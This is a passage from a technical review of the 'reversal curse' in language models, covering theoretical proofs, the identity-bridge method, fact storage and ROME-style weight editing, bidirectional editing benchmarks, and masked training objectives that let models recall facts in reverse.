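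*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) summarises the argument slightly differently, saying that B's tokens receive no gradient updates while the model learns "A is B" because they are not in the context. This is true of B's input vector, but its output vector does receive updates. The paper proposes that models which take a candidate answer as part of their input might suffer less from the curse, but leaves this hypothesis for future work.

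### Weight asymmetry

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that the reverse direction stays unlearned throughout training in two simple models. They attribute this to weight asymmetry, meaning that increasing the weight from A to B does not necessarily increase the weight from B to A. The weight from A to B is the logit of B when the input is A, an entry in a table like the one above.

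Their first model is bilinear. Each token x has a fixed random vector with d entries, and training adjusts a single matrix Θ. The logit of y after x is

xᵀ Θ y

The training data consists of pairs, such as authors and books. Every pair appears in both orders except the first, which appears only as x₁ followed by y₁. The test is to predict x₁ from y₁.

A step on the first pair adds a multiple of the matrix x₁y₁ᵀ to Θ, along with smaller corrections for the other tokens. Suppose that both vectors have length 1 and that c is the cosine of the angle between them. Leaving out the corrections, the step changes the two logits in these proportions:

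- forward: x₁ᵀ (x₁y₁ᵀ) y₁ = 1
- reverse: y₁ᵀ (x₁y₁ᵀ) x₁ = c²

If the vectors are perpendicular, the reverse logit gains nothing. If c is 0.1, it gains 1% as much as the forward logit. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the reverse logit gains very little compared with the forward logit.

The theorem extends this from one step to the whole of training. If L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the reverse query, then with high probability, at every time t,

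L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

ε can be any number between 0 and 1, but a smaller ε requires longer vectors. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its starting value. The theorem also covers a model that has already learned other pairs in both directions, as long as it starts with no strong preference among the answers for the new pairs. It therefore applies to a simple form of fine-tuning as well as to training from scratch.

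The second model is a one-layer transformer that takes three-token sentences, "A → B" or "B ← A". The arrows stand for inverse relations such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". Some pairs appear in both orders and the rest in only one. Zhu and colleagues start the weights at zero and assume that the arrow, the last token before the prediction, does not attend to itself. The entity always has an attention weight of 1 because it is the only other token. The prediction therefore depends only on the entity's row in an M × M table of logits, where M is the vocabulary size.

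Zhu and colleagues analyze a version of the four-token example with a larger vocabulary. They prove that under stochastic gradient descent, the probability of every trained sentence approaches 1, while the probability of the correct answer to a reverse query never exceeds 1/M, the level of a random guess. Jeon and colleagues' finding that the weight from B to A has zero gradient is part of a similar proof, which they wrote as a comparison for their theory of masked diffusion.

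In this simplified model, the arrow has no effect on the output, so the prediction after "A →" is the same as after "A ←". The model can't represent the rule that one relation is the inverse of the other, so it couldn't have learned it from the pairs that appear in both orders. The theorem explains why learning a fact in one order doesn't teach the model the reverse, but it does less to explain why larger models, which do distinguish relations, fail to learn reversal from thousands of examples.

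The same method also shows that learning "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences does not teach a model to go from A to C in one step.

Zhu and colleagues also considered two ways of forcing the weights to be symmetric. One is to constrain them so that a model that learns a fact always learns its reverse, but this requires building in a constraint for every pair of inverse relations. The other is to use a loss function that treats both orders alike, which might lead a model trained on "John is tall" to produce "tall is John".

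### Tests on deeper transformers

To see whether the result holds beyond one layer, Zhu and colleagues trained 24-layer GPT-2-style transformers from scratch. The data had 200 pairs of random tokens, 140 in both orders and 60 in only one, which made 340 training sentences. After 3,000 passes through the data, the models had learned these sentences almost perfectly. On the 60 reverse queries, they assigned the correct answer no more probability than a uniform guess over the 800-token vocabulary would, and sometimes less. These figures are averages over 10 runs.

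The failure persisted with 12 and 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, with names of up to three tokens, and with three ways of handling token position. It also persisted whether or not the token vectors could change during training. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token in both input and output, so sharing vectors is evidently not enough for a model to learn a fact in reverse.

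The researchers also reported "weights" for the 24-layer model, which were the logits it assigned to an entity's partner when given only that entity as input. The logits were large for every direction in the training data and close to zero for the missing direction. This matches the theory, but it is weak evidence that asymmetric weights cause the reversal curse. In a deep network, these logits are outputs that depend on all the layers, so they mostly show the same failure again.

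The experiments are more useful as a check on the bilinear theorem, which requires unrealistically long vectors. For 100 pairs and a vocabulary of 200 tokens, the vectors must have more than 10²¹ entries, while those in large language models have thousands. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, far shorter vectors were enough. The models still failed at reversal when the vectors had many fewer entries than the vocabulary had tokens, and most pairs of token vectors remained close to perpendicular after training.

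### The identity bridge

Zhu and colleagues concluded that a model may need to see B after A in a training sequence before it can predict B from A. But Ma and colleagues later proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to predict A from B without any sentence in which A follows B, if the training data also contains sentences that map each entity to itself. They call these sentences the identity bridge.

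Roughly, this works because training brings input and output vectors closer together. "A then B" brings A's input vector closer to B's output vector, while "A then A" and "B then B" bring each token's input vector closer to its own output vector. All four vectors end up near one another, including B's input vector and A's output vector, even though no training sentence paired those two directly.

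The four-token table can't reproduce this because its rows are independent. A step on "B1 then B1" would raise p(B1 | B1) and lower p(A1 | B1) from 0.25 to about 0.175. Ma and colleagues write the table as the product of two matrices, called the output and value matrices, and apply gradient descent to both instead of training the table directly.

This matters because many tables fit the same training data, and the form of the model influences which of them gradient descent finds. For a product of two matrices, earlier work showed that long training favours a table with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its independent directions. It tends to be small when the rows of the table repeat a few shared patterns. Ma and colleagues therefore study the following problem:

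minimise ½ ‖W‖², subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

Here W is the table and ‖W‖ is its nuclear norm. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

A single couple, Alice and Bob, is enough to show the effect. Let f be the weight from Alice to Alice, l from Alice to Bob, m from Bob to Bob, and g from Bob to Alice. The forward fact "Alice's husband is Bob" needs l, and the reverse query needs g. The nuclear norm of this two-by-two table is

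√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

If training requires only l = 1, the norm is smallest when the other weights are zero. With f and m at zero, the norm is 1 + |g|, so any reverse link increases it. If the bridge sentences also require f = 1 and m = 1, the norm is about 2.24 when g is 0 but exactly 2 when g is 1. The lowest-norm table now has a reverse link as strong as the forward one. All four of its entries are 1, so it doesn't distinguish Alice from Bob. The real problem has many couples and further constraints, but the same expression appears in the proof and makes up most of the norm when there are many pairs.

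The full table has four blocks, plus a column for the relation. In each block, the diagonal holds the weights between partners, or between an entity and itself, and the other positions hold the weights between unrelated entities. The two theorems compare these blocks:

- **Forward facts alone (Theorem 3.3).** The block from A entities to B entities has a positive diagonal. In the block from B to A, the diagonal is no different from the rest. Given Bob and the relation "wife", the model assigns the same logit to Alice as to every other wife, so the margin is exactly zero.
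- **Forward facts and identity sentences (Theorem 3.4).** The blocks from A to A and from B to B have positive diagonals because the training data requires them. The block from B to A also acquires a positive diagonal, although no example requires it. The margin is positive, and Alice outranks every other entity, including Bob.

Both theorems assume that the minimisation problem has a unique solution. The earlier result guarantees only that gradient descent heads towards a point that meets some necessary conditions for an optimum, so training may not reach the solution the theorems describe. Ma and colleagues therefore trained the one-layer model on 10 pairs. Its weights matched the predicted blocks. With the bridge, it answered all 10 reverse queries correctly, but without the bridge, the correct answers ranked no higher than at the start of training.

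### The bridge in a one-billion-parameter model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They paired real first names at random to make 100 couples, and did the same for 100 parents and children. For each couple, the training data contained three facts, worded as questions with short answers:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
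- The name of Bob is Bob.

The test was to name the wife of Bob. The model scored zero after training on forward facts alone, but with the bridge it reached about 50% on both datasets. The paper defines the score as the fraction of reverse questions answered correctly and does not specify how closely an answer had to match. Picking one of the 100 wives at random would score 1%, so the 50% score is not due to chance.

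The abstract of the conference version by Ma and colleagues gives 40% instead of 50%. The higher figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the weight decay setting that scored best on the reverse questions themselves. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, which also favours a small nuclear norm. Accuracy was 55% at the best setting, between 42% and 50% at four other settings, and 12% at the lowest. The effect therefore requires weight decay in the right range, but not one exact value.

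The wording of the bridge mattered more. With the paper's standard example, "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to answer the reverse questions. With a wording that used "The wife of Alice's husband", it reached about 50%. The two wordings are equivalent in the one-layer theory, because "wife" and "husband" cancel out to leave Alice. The proof helped the researchers find a method that works, but it does not explain why the wordings gave different results in the real model.

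They interpret the successful wording as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines facts from separate training examples. For example, if a model learns that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike also lives in Japan, it may infer that Mike speaks Japanese too. Similarly, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, and the training data includes the identity of the wife of Alice's husband, so the model may infer that Bob has the same wife.

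A model can also easily learn the wrong rule from sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The answer already appears in the question, so the model can get it right by copying the name after "wife of". If it did this on the test, it would answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Within a few training steps, the model gave the copied answer almost every time. The share of copied answers fell to around 10% over the first 200 steps and then slowly rose again, reaching about 60% with the plain bridge sentences. Copying can't produce a correct answer on the test, so it doesn't inflate the 50%. Ma and colleagues think it is one reason the model did not do better.

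Name length also had a large effect. The model answered nearly 100% of the reverse questions when the "names" were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names such as Sophia, and 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. Many full names are longer than three tokens. The training schedule was also favourable, because all the sentences about a couple were in the same batch, so each gradient step combined the forward fact with its bridge. In ordinary pretraining, such sentences would be scattered across the data.

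The bridge never states that Bob's wife is Alice, but it trains the model to output "Alice" as the answer to a question about a wife. This agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues, who found that models learn to reverse a fact only when training makes A a prediction target. The experiment shows that next-token prediction doesn't always lead to the curse, but not that a model can learn to reverse a fact from forward sentences alone.

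### What the proofs assume

Theorem 3.4 depends heavily on how Ma and colleagues represent the relations. They set the vector for "wife" to the exact negative of the vector for "husband", and the vector for the identity relation to zero. They justify this by observing that relations often correspond to directions in a model's embedding space. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

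The bridge links Bob to Alice more strongly than to any other wife, but it also links Bob to himself. The negative vector makes the model choose Alice instead. In training, the "husband" vector shifts the output from the first group of names to the second, so its negative shifts the output back. If "wife" had an unrelated vector that never occurred in training, the table with the smallest norm would give it no weight. The question about Bob's wife would then have the same effect as the question about Bob's name, and the model would answer "Bob". So assuming that the "wife" vector is the negative of the "husband" vector supplies half of the inversion in advance. This isn't sufficient alone, since Theorem 3.3 makes the same assumption and the reverse margin is still zero.

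The assumption is more reasonable for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because a pretrained model has presumably learned something about how husbands and wives are related. Nobody has shown that the vectors in Llama are close to exact opposites, or that the 1B model's success depends on this.

Attention plays almost no part in either set of proofs. Zhu and colleagues use three-token sentences, which leave only one token to attend to. Ma and colleagues fix the attention so that the entity and the relation always count equally. In a real sentence, the model has to find the relevant words among many others. Zhu and colleagues also analyze a slightly harder case, in which relations have two tokens. Under further assumptions, they find that the model learns to focus its attention on the entity and that the reversal curse still occurs.

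The proofs also make the simplifying assumption that token vectors are nearly perpendicular. This suits random tokens, but real names and descriptions share words and meanings. By the c² calculation, a modest similarity between A and B would transfer only a small part of the learning to the reverse direction. Shared tokens can have a larger effect. When Zhu and colleagues gave the three entities in each chain a shared token, the model could go directly from the first entity to the last, which it couldn't do with unrelated tokens. Similarly, a mother and son with the same surname may be easier to connect than Mary Lee Pfeiffer and Tom Cruise.

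Finally, both one-layer transformers have only attention and an output table, with no MLP layers. The failure doesn't depend on this, since it also appears in full-sized transformers. But in the proofs, each fact is stored in a single table of token-to-token weights, whereas in most accounts of large models, facts are stored in the MLP layers, where many weights contribute to each one.

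## Where facts sit in the network, and what weight edits show

If MLP layers store facts as key-value pairs, the reversal curse follows from the arithmetic. One matrix of weights can hold many such pairs.

### One-way lookup in a small matrix

To store a value v under a key k, we can add their outer product, v kᵀ, to the matrix W. Each entry of the outer product is one entry of v multiplied by one entry of k. If k has length 1, multiplying by k returns v:

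(v kᵀ) k = v (kᵀ k) = v

Suppose the key for "Eiffel Tower" is (1, 0) and the value that favours "Paris" is (3, 1). Their outer product has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). We can store another fact in the same matrix, with (0, 1) as the key for "Rome" and (−1, 2) as the value that favours "Colosseum". Adding the two outer products gives a matrix W with the rows (3, −1) and (1, 2), and both lookups work:

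- W (1, 0) = (3, 1), so "Eiffel Tower" leads to "Paris".
- W (0, 1) = (−1, 2), so "Rome" leads to "Colosseum".

To get from "Paris" back to "Eiffel Tower", we could multiply W by the value for "Paris", (3, 1), but this gives (8, 5), a mixture of the two values that resembles neither key. Multiplying by the transpose Wᵀ, which swaps the rows and columns, gives (10, −1), which points almost exactly in the direction of the Eiffel Tower's key. The matrix therefore contains enough information to reverse the fact, but a model answering a question multiplies by W and never by Wᵀ. Training uses Wᵀ to pass gradients back through the layers, but only to calculate how the weights should change.

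In a real model, there is another obstacle to recalling a fact in reverse. When "Paris" appears in a prompt, the layer forms the key for Paris as an input, which is a different vector from the value that favours "Paris" as an output. The key also has more dimensions than the value, because an MLP layer expands its input to make the key.

### From the subject's name to the answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where this lookup happens. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original vector at one layer and one token at a time and measured how much of the probability returned. Restoring the vector at the last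 token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token the MLP layers contributed far more than attention (up to 6.6 points against 1.6), while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the position where the model predicts the answer. Berglund and colleagues cite three papers by Geva and colleagues, from 2021 to 2023, that also describe facts as directed key-value pairs in the MLP layers.

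The model processes "The Space Needle" before "is in downtown", so while processing the subject it has no information about which property the prompt will require. Jacques Thibodeau (2022) explains in *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about this research, that the MLP layers must therefore write many properties of the subject at once. Attention later selects the relevant one.

This account also explains why a reverse query fails. In "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", the end of her name triggers a lookup under her key, which returns nothing about a son if the training text never put her name before his. Her name is among the properties stored under Tom Cruise's key, but the model would recall it only while reading his name, which is not in the prompt. Attention therefore has no position from which to copy it. Listing his name as an option creates such a position, which would explain why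 fine-tuned models did better on multiple-choice questions.

### The lookup-table argument

The commenter who compared the model's memory to a lookup table was Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks. He described how a model might store the fact about Tom Cruise's mother:

1. An early attention head copies information about "Tom" to the position of "Cruise".
2. A neuron in an MLP layer responds when the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom".
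3. The neuron's output weights favour "Mary" as the next token, "Lee" as the one after that, and "Pfeiffer" as the third.
4. Late attention heads pass "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" on to the positions where the model needs them.

The reverse fact would need a neuron that recognises "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and outputs "Tom". Recognising a name involves the input embeddings, the early layers and the input weights of neurons, while producing one involves the neurons' output weights, the late layers and the final conversion to token scores. Training on the forward fact therefore doesn't require any change to the weights that recognise her name and produce his.

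Nanda saw no reasonable way to make such a table symmetrical. The rule "if A is B, then B is A" holds for any A and B, so applying it requires something like a variable, a slot that can hold any name. He argued that in stored knowledge, each direction in the model's vector space has a fixed meaning, and nothing can act as a variable. A fact in the prompt is different because attention can copy whatever name is in the right place.

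In a reply in the same thread, a commenter proposed giving two equivalent entities opposite vectors, so that multiplying either by −1 gives the other, but noted that this fails with three equivalent entities. If B is −A and C is −B, then C equals A, when it should be −A.

Nanda sketched his neuron as a plausible mechanism and did not claim to have found it in a model. The distinction between recognising and producing a name is the stronger part of his argument, since the influence-function scores and the proofs for one-layer models support it. His doubts about symmetry now look too strong, because a model trained with the identity bridge learned to answer many reverse questions.

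### Editing one entry

If a model stores a fact under the subject's key, an editor should be able to change the fact by rewriting that entry. Meng and colleagues built a method for this called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it works as follows:

1. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end with "Eiffel Tower" and averages the keys that a chosen MLP layer forms at the last token. The average is k.
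2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome", while changing its predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible.
3. It replaces the layer's matrix W with

W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)

The matrix C describes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse limits the damage to other stored facts. If C is the identity matrix and k has length 1, the formula becomes W + (v − Wk) kᵀ. This is the outer product from the small example, with the old value subtracted.

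In that example, let (2, −2) be a value that favours "Rome". The edit changes the rows of W to (2, −1) and (−2, 2). The Eiffel Tower's key now returns (2, −2), but Rome's key still returns (−1, 2), the value for "Colosseum".

Thibodeau saw the same thing when he tried ROME on GPT-2 and GPT-J. If the prompt contained "Eiffel Tower", the edited model wrote as though the tower stood in Rome. If the prompt started from Rome and didn't name the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum. He swapped the subject and object of many other edits and reports the same result every time. The edited model also continued to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris when the prompt started from Paris. Meng and colleagues had already listed the directionality of edits as a limitation of ROME. They wrote that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same sentence with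 its halves swapped, so changing both takes two edits.

The edits were narrow in other ways too. Thibodeau changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, but the edit took effect only when her name was in the prompt. When a prompt identified her by one of her films, the model still answered "French". This is not a reversal, because the question still goes from a person to her language. Similarly, an edit to the origin of "cheese" did not affect the model's answer about *fromage*.

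The edit did shift the probabilities for some other cheeses, such as cheddar. The outer product may explain this. In the simplified formula, a different key k′ receives the change multiplied by kᵀk′, so a key whose dot product with the edited one is 0.3 receives 30% of the change. Similar words may have similar keys, while "Rome" and "Eiffel Tower" probably don't. But Thibodeau's tests were informal, and he warned that the cheese results depended heavily on the wording of the prompts.

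### Success rates in both directions

Xu and colleagues measured the effect systematically with a benchmark called BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing). Each edit makes the model treat a false statement as true. For example, an edit may change the country whose capital is Paris from France to England. The reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", and the edited model should answer "Paris". The yes-or-no version is "Is the capital of England Paris?" The researchers kept only edits for which the unedited model gave the real-world answer, which is London in this example.

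The table shows results for five of the nine editing methods tested, on LLaMA-3 8B, using relations that have a single correct answer in reverse. AlphaEdit is a newer method that, like ROME, locates the weights to change. WISE leaves the original weights alone and adds a separate memory. IKE changes no weights and puts the new fact into the prompt, together with examples.

| Method | Trained direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes-or-no question |
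|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
| IKE | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

The pattern was the same on Qwen-3 8B, a newer model, where ROME scored 98.1% forwards and 0.3% on open reverse questions. WISE did somewhat better in reverse, scoring 9.0%.

The yes-or-no scores are much higher, but they are weak evidence of reverse recall. The question about England contains the word "Paris", the subject of the edit, so the model can recall the edited fact in the forward direction and check the question against it. The correct answer was also always "yes", so an edit that made the model more likely to agree would have raised the score. Even this easier test showed a large gap between directions when the researchers edited definitions of concepts instead of facts about entities. After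 editing with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, GPT-J produced the new definition 99.7% of the time but accepted the reversed statement only 9.9% of the time.

BAKE is a harder test than the experiments on invented celebrities because the reverse question already has an answer. To succeed, an edit must make "Paris" more likely than "London" after a question about England. IKE often failed at this even with the new fact in the prompt, whereas GPT-3 had reversed almost every invented fact in its prompt. In most of IKE's errors, the model gave the original answer. For instance, it still named Ed Cobb after an edit that made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love".

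Low accuracy alone therefore can't show that the weight edits had no effect in reverse, since the new answer could become slightly more likely and still rank below the old one. Xu and colleagues checked the probabilities on LLaMA-3 8B and found that, for most methods, the new answer was no more likely than before the edit, and sometimes less likely. The probability of the old answer hardly changed.

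An earlier version of the paper, *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (2023), also proposed a method called BIRD, which edits with objectives in both directions. The later version drops this method and recommends combining weight edits with information in the prompt. When the researchers added such information after ROME and MEMIT edits, reverse accuracy rose considerably but stayed below IKE's. They suspect changing the weights damages the model's ability to use its prompt.

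The problem also occurs in masked diffusion models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit fitted to one key can still fail when the query comes from the other side of the statement. This suggests that a two-way training objective doesn't by itself make an edit work in both directions. The paper proposes Multi-View Edit, which builds keys from both sides and installs both. This amounts to the two edits that Meng and colleagues said were necessary.

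### From edits back to storage

Berglund and colleagues took ROME's one-way edits as a sign that language models may store a fact differently depending on its direction. The edits are poor evidence for this, because ROME uses an outer product to add a single key-value pair, with the key computed from the subject. Such an edit would be one-way even in a model that had learned all its original facts in both directions.

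The fine-tuning result in BAKE is less open to this objection, since fine-tuning doesn't choose a key in advance. However, the experiment trains the model on the new fact in one order, so it largely repeats the earlier fine-tuning experiments. The outcome depends on the model as well as the method. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports that the same kind of edit spreads to the reverse fact in some models trained from scratch but not in others.

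Thibodeau's observation about Paris seems more informative, because it concerns a fact the model learned in pretraining. If a single entry had supplied both "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower", overwriting it should have damaged both. The second survived, which suggests separate entries. But the edit may have overridden the original fact without erasing it. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so a large enough contribution from the edited layer can outweigh "Paris" while other layers still supply it. The model could then use a shared entry in those layers to answer the reverse question.

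For the same reason, a successful edit doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer. ROME edits the same preset layer for every fact (layer 6 in GPT-J), and Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers would work. Thibodeau notes that edits work better when MEMIT spreads them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), which also makes it less likely that a fact is stored in a single location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found surprising differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where edits succeed.

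The evidence for which token matters is stronger than the evidence for which layer matters. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name. Edits at earlier or later tokens either failed to carry over to other wordings or affected unrelated facts. Causal tracing had identified the same token, so two different methods agree, although an edit can succeed there for reasons unrelated to where the fact was originally stored.

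### Keyed by the subject or by whatever came first

The account so far treats the subject of a fact as the key. But in Meng and colleagues' prompts, the subject always comes before the object, so their experiments can't show whether a model stores facts under the thing they are about, such as a person or a building, or under whatever the training text mentioned first.

The description-first facts about invented celebrities count against the first possibility, because the description worked as a cue for those facts and the person's name did not. For newly learned facts, the order of the entities seems to matter more than their type.

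Calling the description the subject, as it is grammatically in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", would save the subject account, but "subject" would then mean little more than "first entity", and the two accounts would make the same prediction. To distinguish them, an experimenter could train a model on sentences such as "In Paris stands the Eiffel Tower", where the place comes first but the tower is the grammatical subject. The experimenter could then use causal tracing to check whether the model recalls the fact at the last token of "Paris".

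Lin and colleagues found that models are biased towards starting recall from names, so names may still have a special role in it. A model could store each new fact under the first entity mentioned and still search for it under the name when both are in the prompt.

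## The left-to-right objective and what happens when it is changed

Allen-Zhu and Li blamed left-to-right training for their models' reversal failures. If they were right, a model that learns the same sentences with a different objective should be able to reverse them. Several groups have since tested this with small models trained from scratch and with large pretrained ones.

### One distribution, many factorizations

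Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a more general failure. There are D! ways to factorize the probability of a text of D tokens, one for each order of the tokens. Ten tokens already have 3,628,800 orders, while two tokens have only two:

p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂)

The two sides are equal in any consistent distribution. But a network computes each factor separately, and next-token prediction trains only the factors on the left. In the paper's definition, a model suffers from the factorization curse if, for some order σ other than the training order σ₀,

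∏ₜ p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(<t)) ≠ ∏ₜ p(x_σ₀(t) | x_σ₀(<t))

Here x_σ(t) is the t-th token in the order σ, and x_σ(<t) is the sequence of tokens before it in that order. Almost every network meets this condition if it is taken literally, since the two products will rarely be exactly equal. The definition becomes useful when the gap between them is large, as when a model predicts B from A perfectly but predicts A from B no better than chance.

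The definition also covers searches by attribute, like Allen-Zhu and Li's task of naming a person from a biography. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of finding a footballer in a memorised database by position and nationality.

### Masking at a random rate

One remedy is to train the model on every order. For two tokens, the average over both orders is

½ [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁)] + ½ [log p(x₂) + log p(x₁ | x₂)]

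Masked training can produce the same four terms. When it hides both tokens, the model predicts each without context, which gives log p(x₁) and log p(x₂). When it hides one, the model predicts that token from the other, which gives the two conditional terms. With suitable weights, the sums are identical. For longer texts, the equivalence requires a new masking rate for each example, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Kitouni and colleagues call this objective MLM-U, and masked diffusion models use essentially the same one.

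BERT's fixed masking rate of 15% does not have this property. Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons to expect it to fail. A model trained only to fill in 15% of a text is poorly prepared to generate a long answer, and a low rate seldom hides all of a long name. If tokens are masked independently, a fixed rate r hides all k tokens of a name with probability rᵏ. For a four-token name and a rate of 15%, that is about one example in 2,000. If the rate is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability is the average of rᵏ over all rates, 1/(k + 1), or one in five for the same name.

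### From invented keys to Wikipedia

Kitouni and colleagues compared the objectives on increasingly realistic tasks. The simplest uses pairs of a key and a value, each made of two tokens that occur nowhere else. The models train on all the pairs and on some of the questions, then answer the remaining questions in both directions. The second task uses biographies of 10,000 invented people, in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li's, and the models must give a birth date from a name or a name from a birth date.

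For the third task, WikiReversal, the researchers took Wikipedia passages with annotated entities and relations and kept the facts whose first entity comes first in the passage. One passage describes Agostino Magliani as a native of Laurino. The forward question is "Where was Agostino Magliani born?" and the reverse question is "Who was born in Laurino?" They removed questions with more than one answer in the dataset. The models, with about 100 million parameters, trained from scratch on all the passages and 80% of the questions. Exact-match accuracy on held-out questions was:

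| Task | Direction | Next-token prediction | Masking at a fixed rate | Masking at a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | forward | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Keys and values | reverse | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Biographies | forward | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Biographies | reverse | 0% | 8% | 68% |
| WikiReversal | forward | 14% | 3.4% | 11% |
| WikiReversal | reverse | 4.3% | 2.7% | 7.9% |

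Uniform masking removed the gap on the first task and most of it on the second. The 68% should be compared with a maximum below 100%, because some people share a birth date. If the dates came from the same 67,200 possibilities as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, even a perfect search would find the right person only about 93% of the time. The models used different architectures, which could have affected the results, but the researchers report consistent results when they ran all the objectives on one architecture.

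A next-token model that also trained on a copy of the data with the tokens reversed still scored 0% in the reverse direction of the first task. The reversed copy taught it to produce each key backwards, but the answer must be in normal order.

A model could pass the first task by treating every relation as symmetrical, so the researchers also ran a version with chains of three entities, A → B → C. The answer to "B →" is C and the answer to "B ←" is A, so a model that ignored the arrow could not reliably answer both. The uniform-rate model answered every question correctly in both directions.

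The WikiReversal scores are too low to count as a solution, and Kitouni and colleagues mark them as only a partial success. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B, a pretrained next-token model, scored 21% forwards and 5.2% in reverse. Its reverse score was about the same before fine-tuning, so training on the passages taught it almost nothing in that direction.

The effect was larger in a second version of the test. In the first version, the researchers held out the forward and reverse questions about a fact together. In the second, they chose the two sets independently, so the training data included the forward question and answer for most of the held-out reverse questions. The uniform-rate model scored 66% forwards and 46% in reverse. The next-token model scored 28% forwards and 6.2% in reverse, although it trained on the same short question-and-answer pairs. Much of the difficulty in the first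 version may therefore have come from learning facts from long passages, which was hard for these small models in either direction.

### Changing how a pretrained model learns

Lv and colleagues tested the objective with GLM, a model that supports training by either next-token prediction or blank filling. In blank filling, the model reads the text on both sides of a gap and then writes the missing words from left to right. They fine-tuned GLM in each way on the name-first facts about invented celebrities.

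They also developed a method called BICO, which lets Llama, a next-token model, train in a similar way. Removing Llama's causal mask alone would not work well, because Llama encodes position through the distance between two words, and in its original training words never attended to words on their right. BICO therefore treats a word three places to the right as if it were three places to the left. It hides 15% of the tokens and has the model predict each hidden token at the position before it, as in ordinary next-token prediction. After training, the model generates text with its normal causal mask.

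| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | next-token prediction | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-2B | blank filling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | next-token prediction | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-10B | blank filling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-7B | next-token prediction | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama-13B | next-token prediction | 58.7% | 0.0% |
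| Llama-13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

The GLM rows make the cleanest comparison because the model, facts and settings are the same and only the objective changes. Although GLM had earlier been trained on blank filling, it could not reverse new facts that it learned by next-token prediction, so the objective used when the model learns a fact matters.

BICO did not help with description-first facts, where the reverse query gives a name and asks for the description. It made the correct description more probable, but the model still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads the model to associate a person with many descriptions, which makes it hard for the model to produce a specific one.

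The masking rate is another possible explanation. A 15% rate would hide all of a 12-token description about once in eight billion examples, so the input almost always included part of the answer during training. Hiding the whole answer can't be necessary, though, since BICO worked for names that it would rarely have hidden completely. A name may be short enough for the model to find its first token and continue from there.

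### A masked copy in the prompt

Pan and colleagues found a way to get a similar effect without changing the attention or the next-token loss. Their method, masked fine-tuning, turns each training document into an exercise for a chat model:

1. It hides between 5% and 95% of the document's tokens at random, with a new rate and new gaps each time.
2. It puts this damaged copy into the prompt, with an instruction to restore the original.
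3. It trains the model to output the complete document, and counts only that output in the loss.

If the copy reads "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the film is in the context when the model has to write "Daphne Barrington". The model is thus trained to predict A from B, even though it still reads and writes from left to right.

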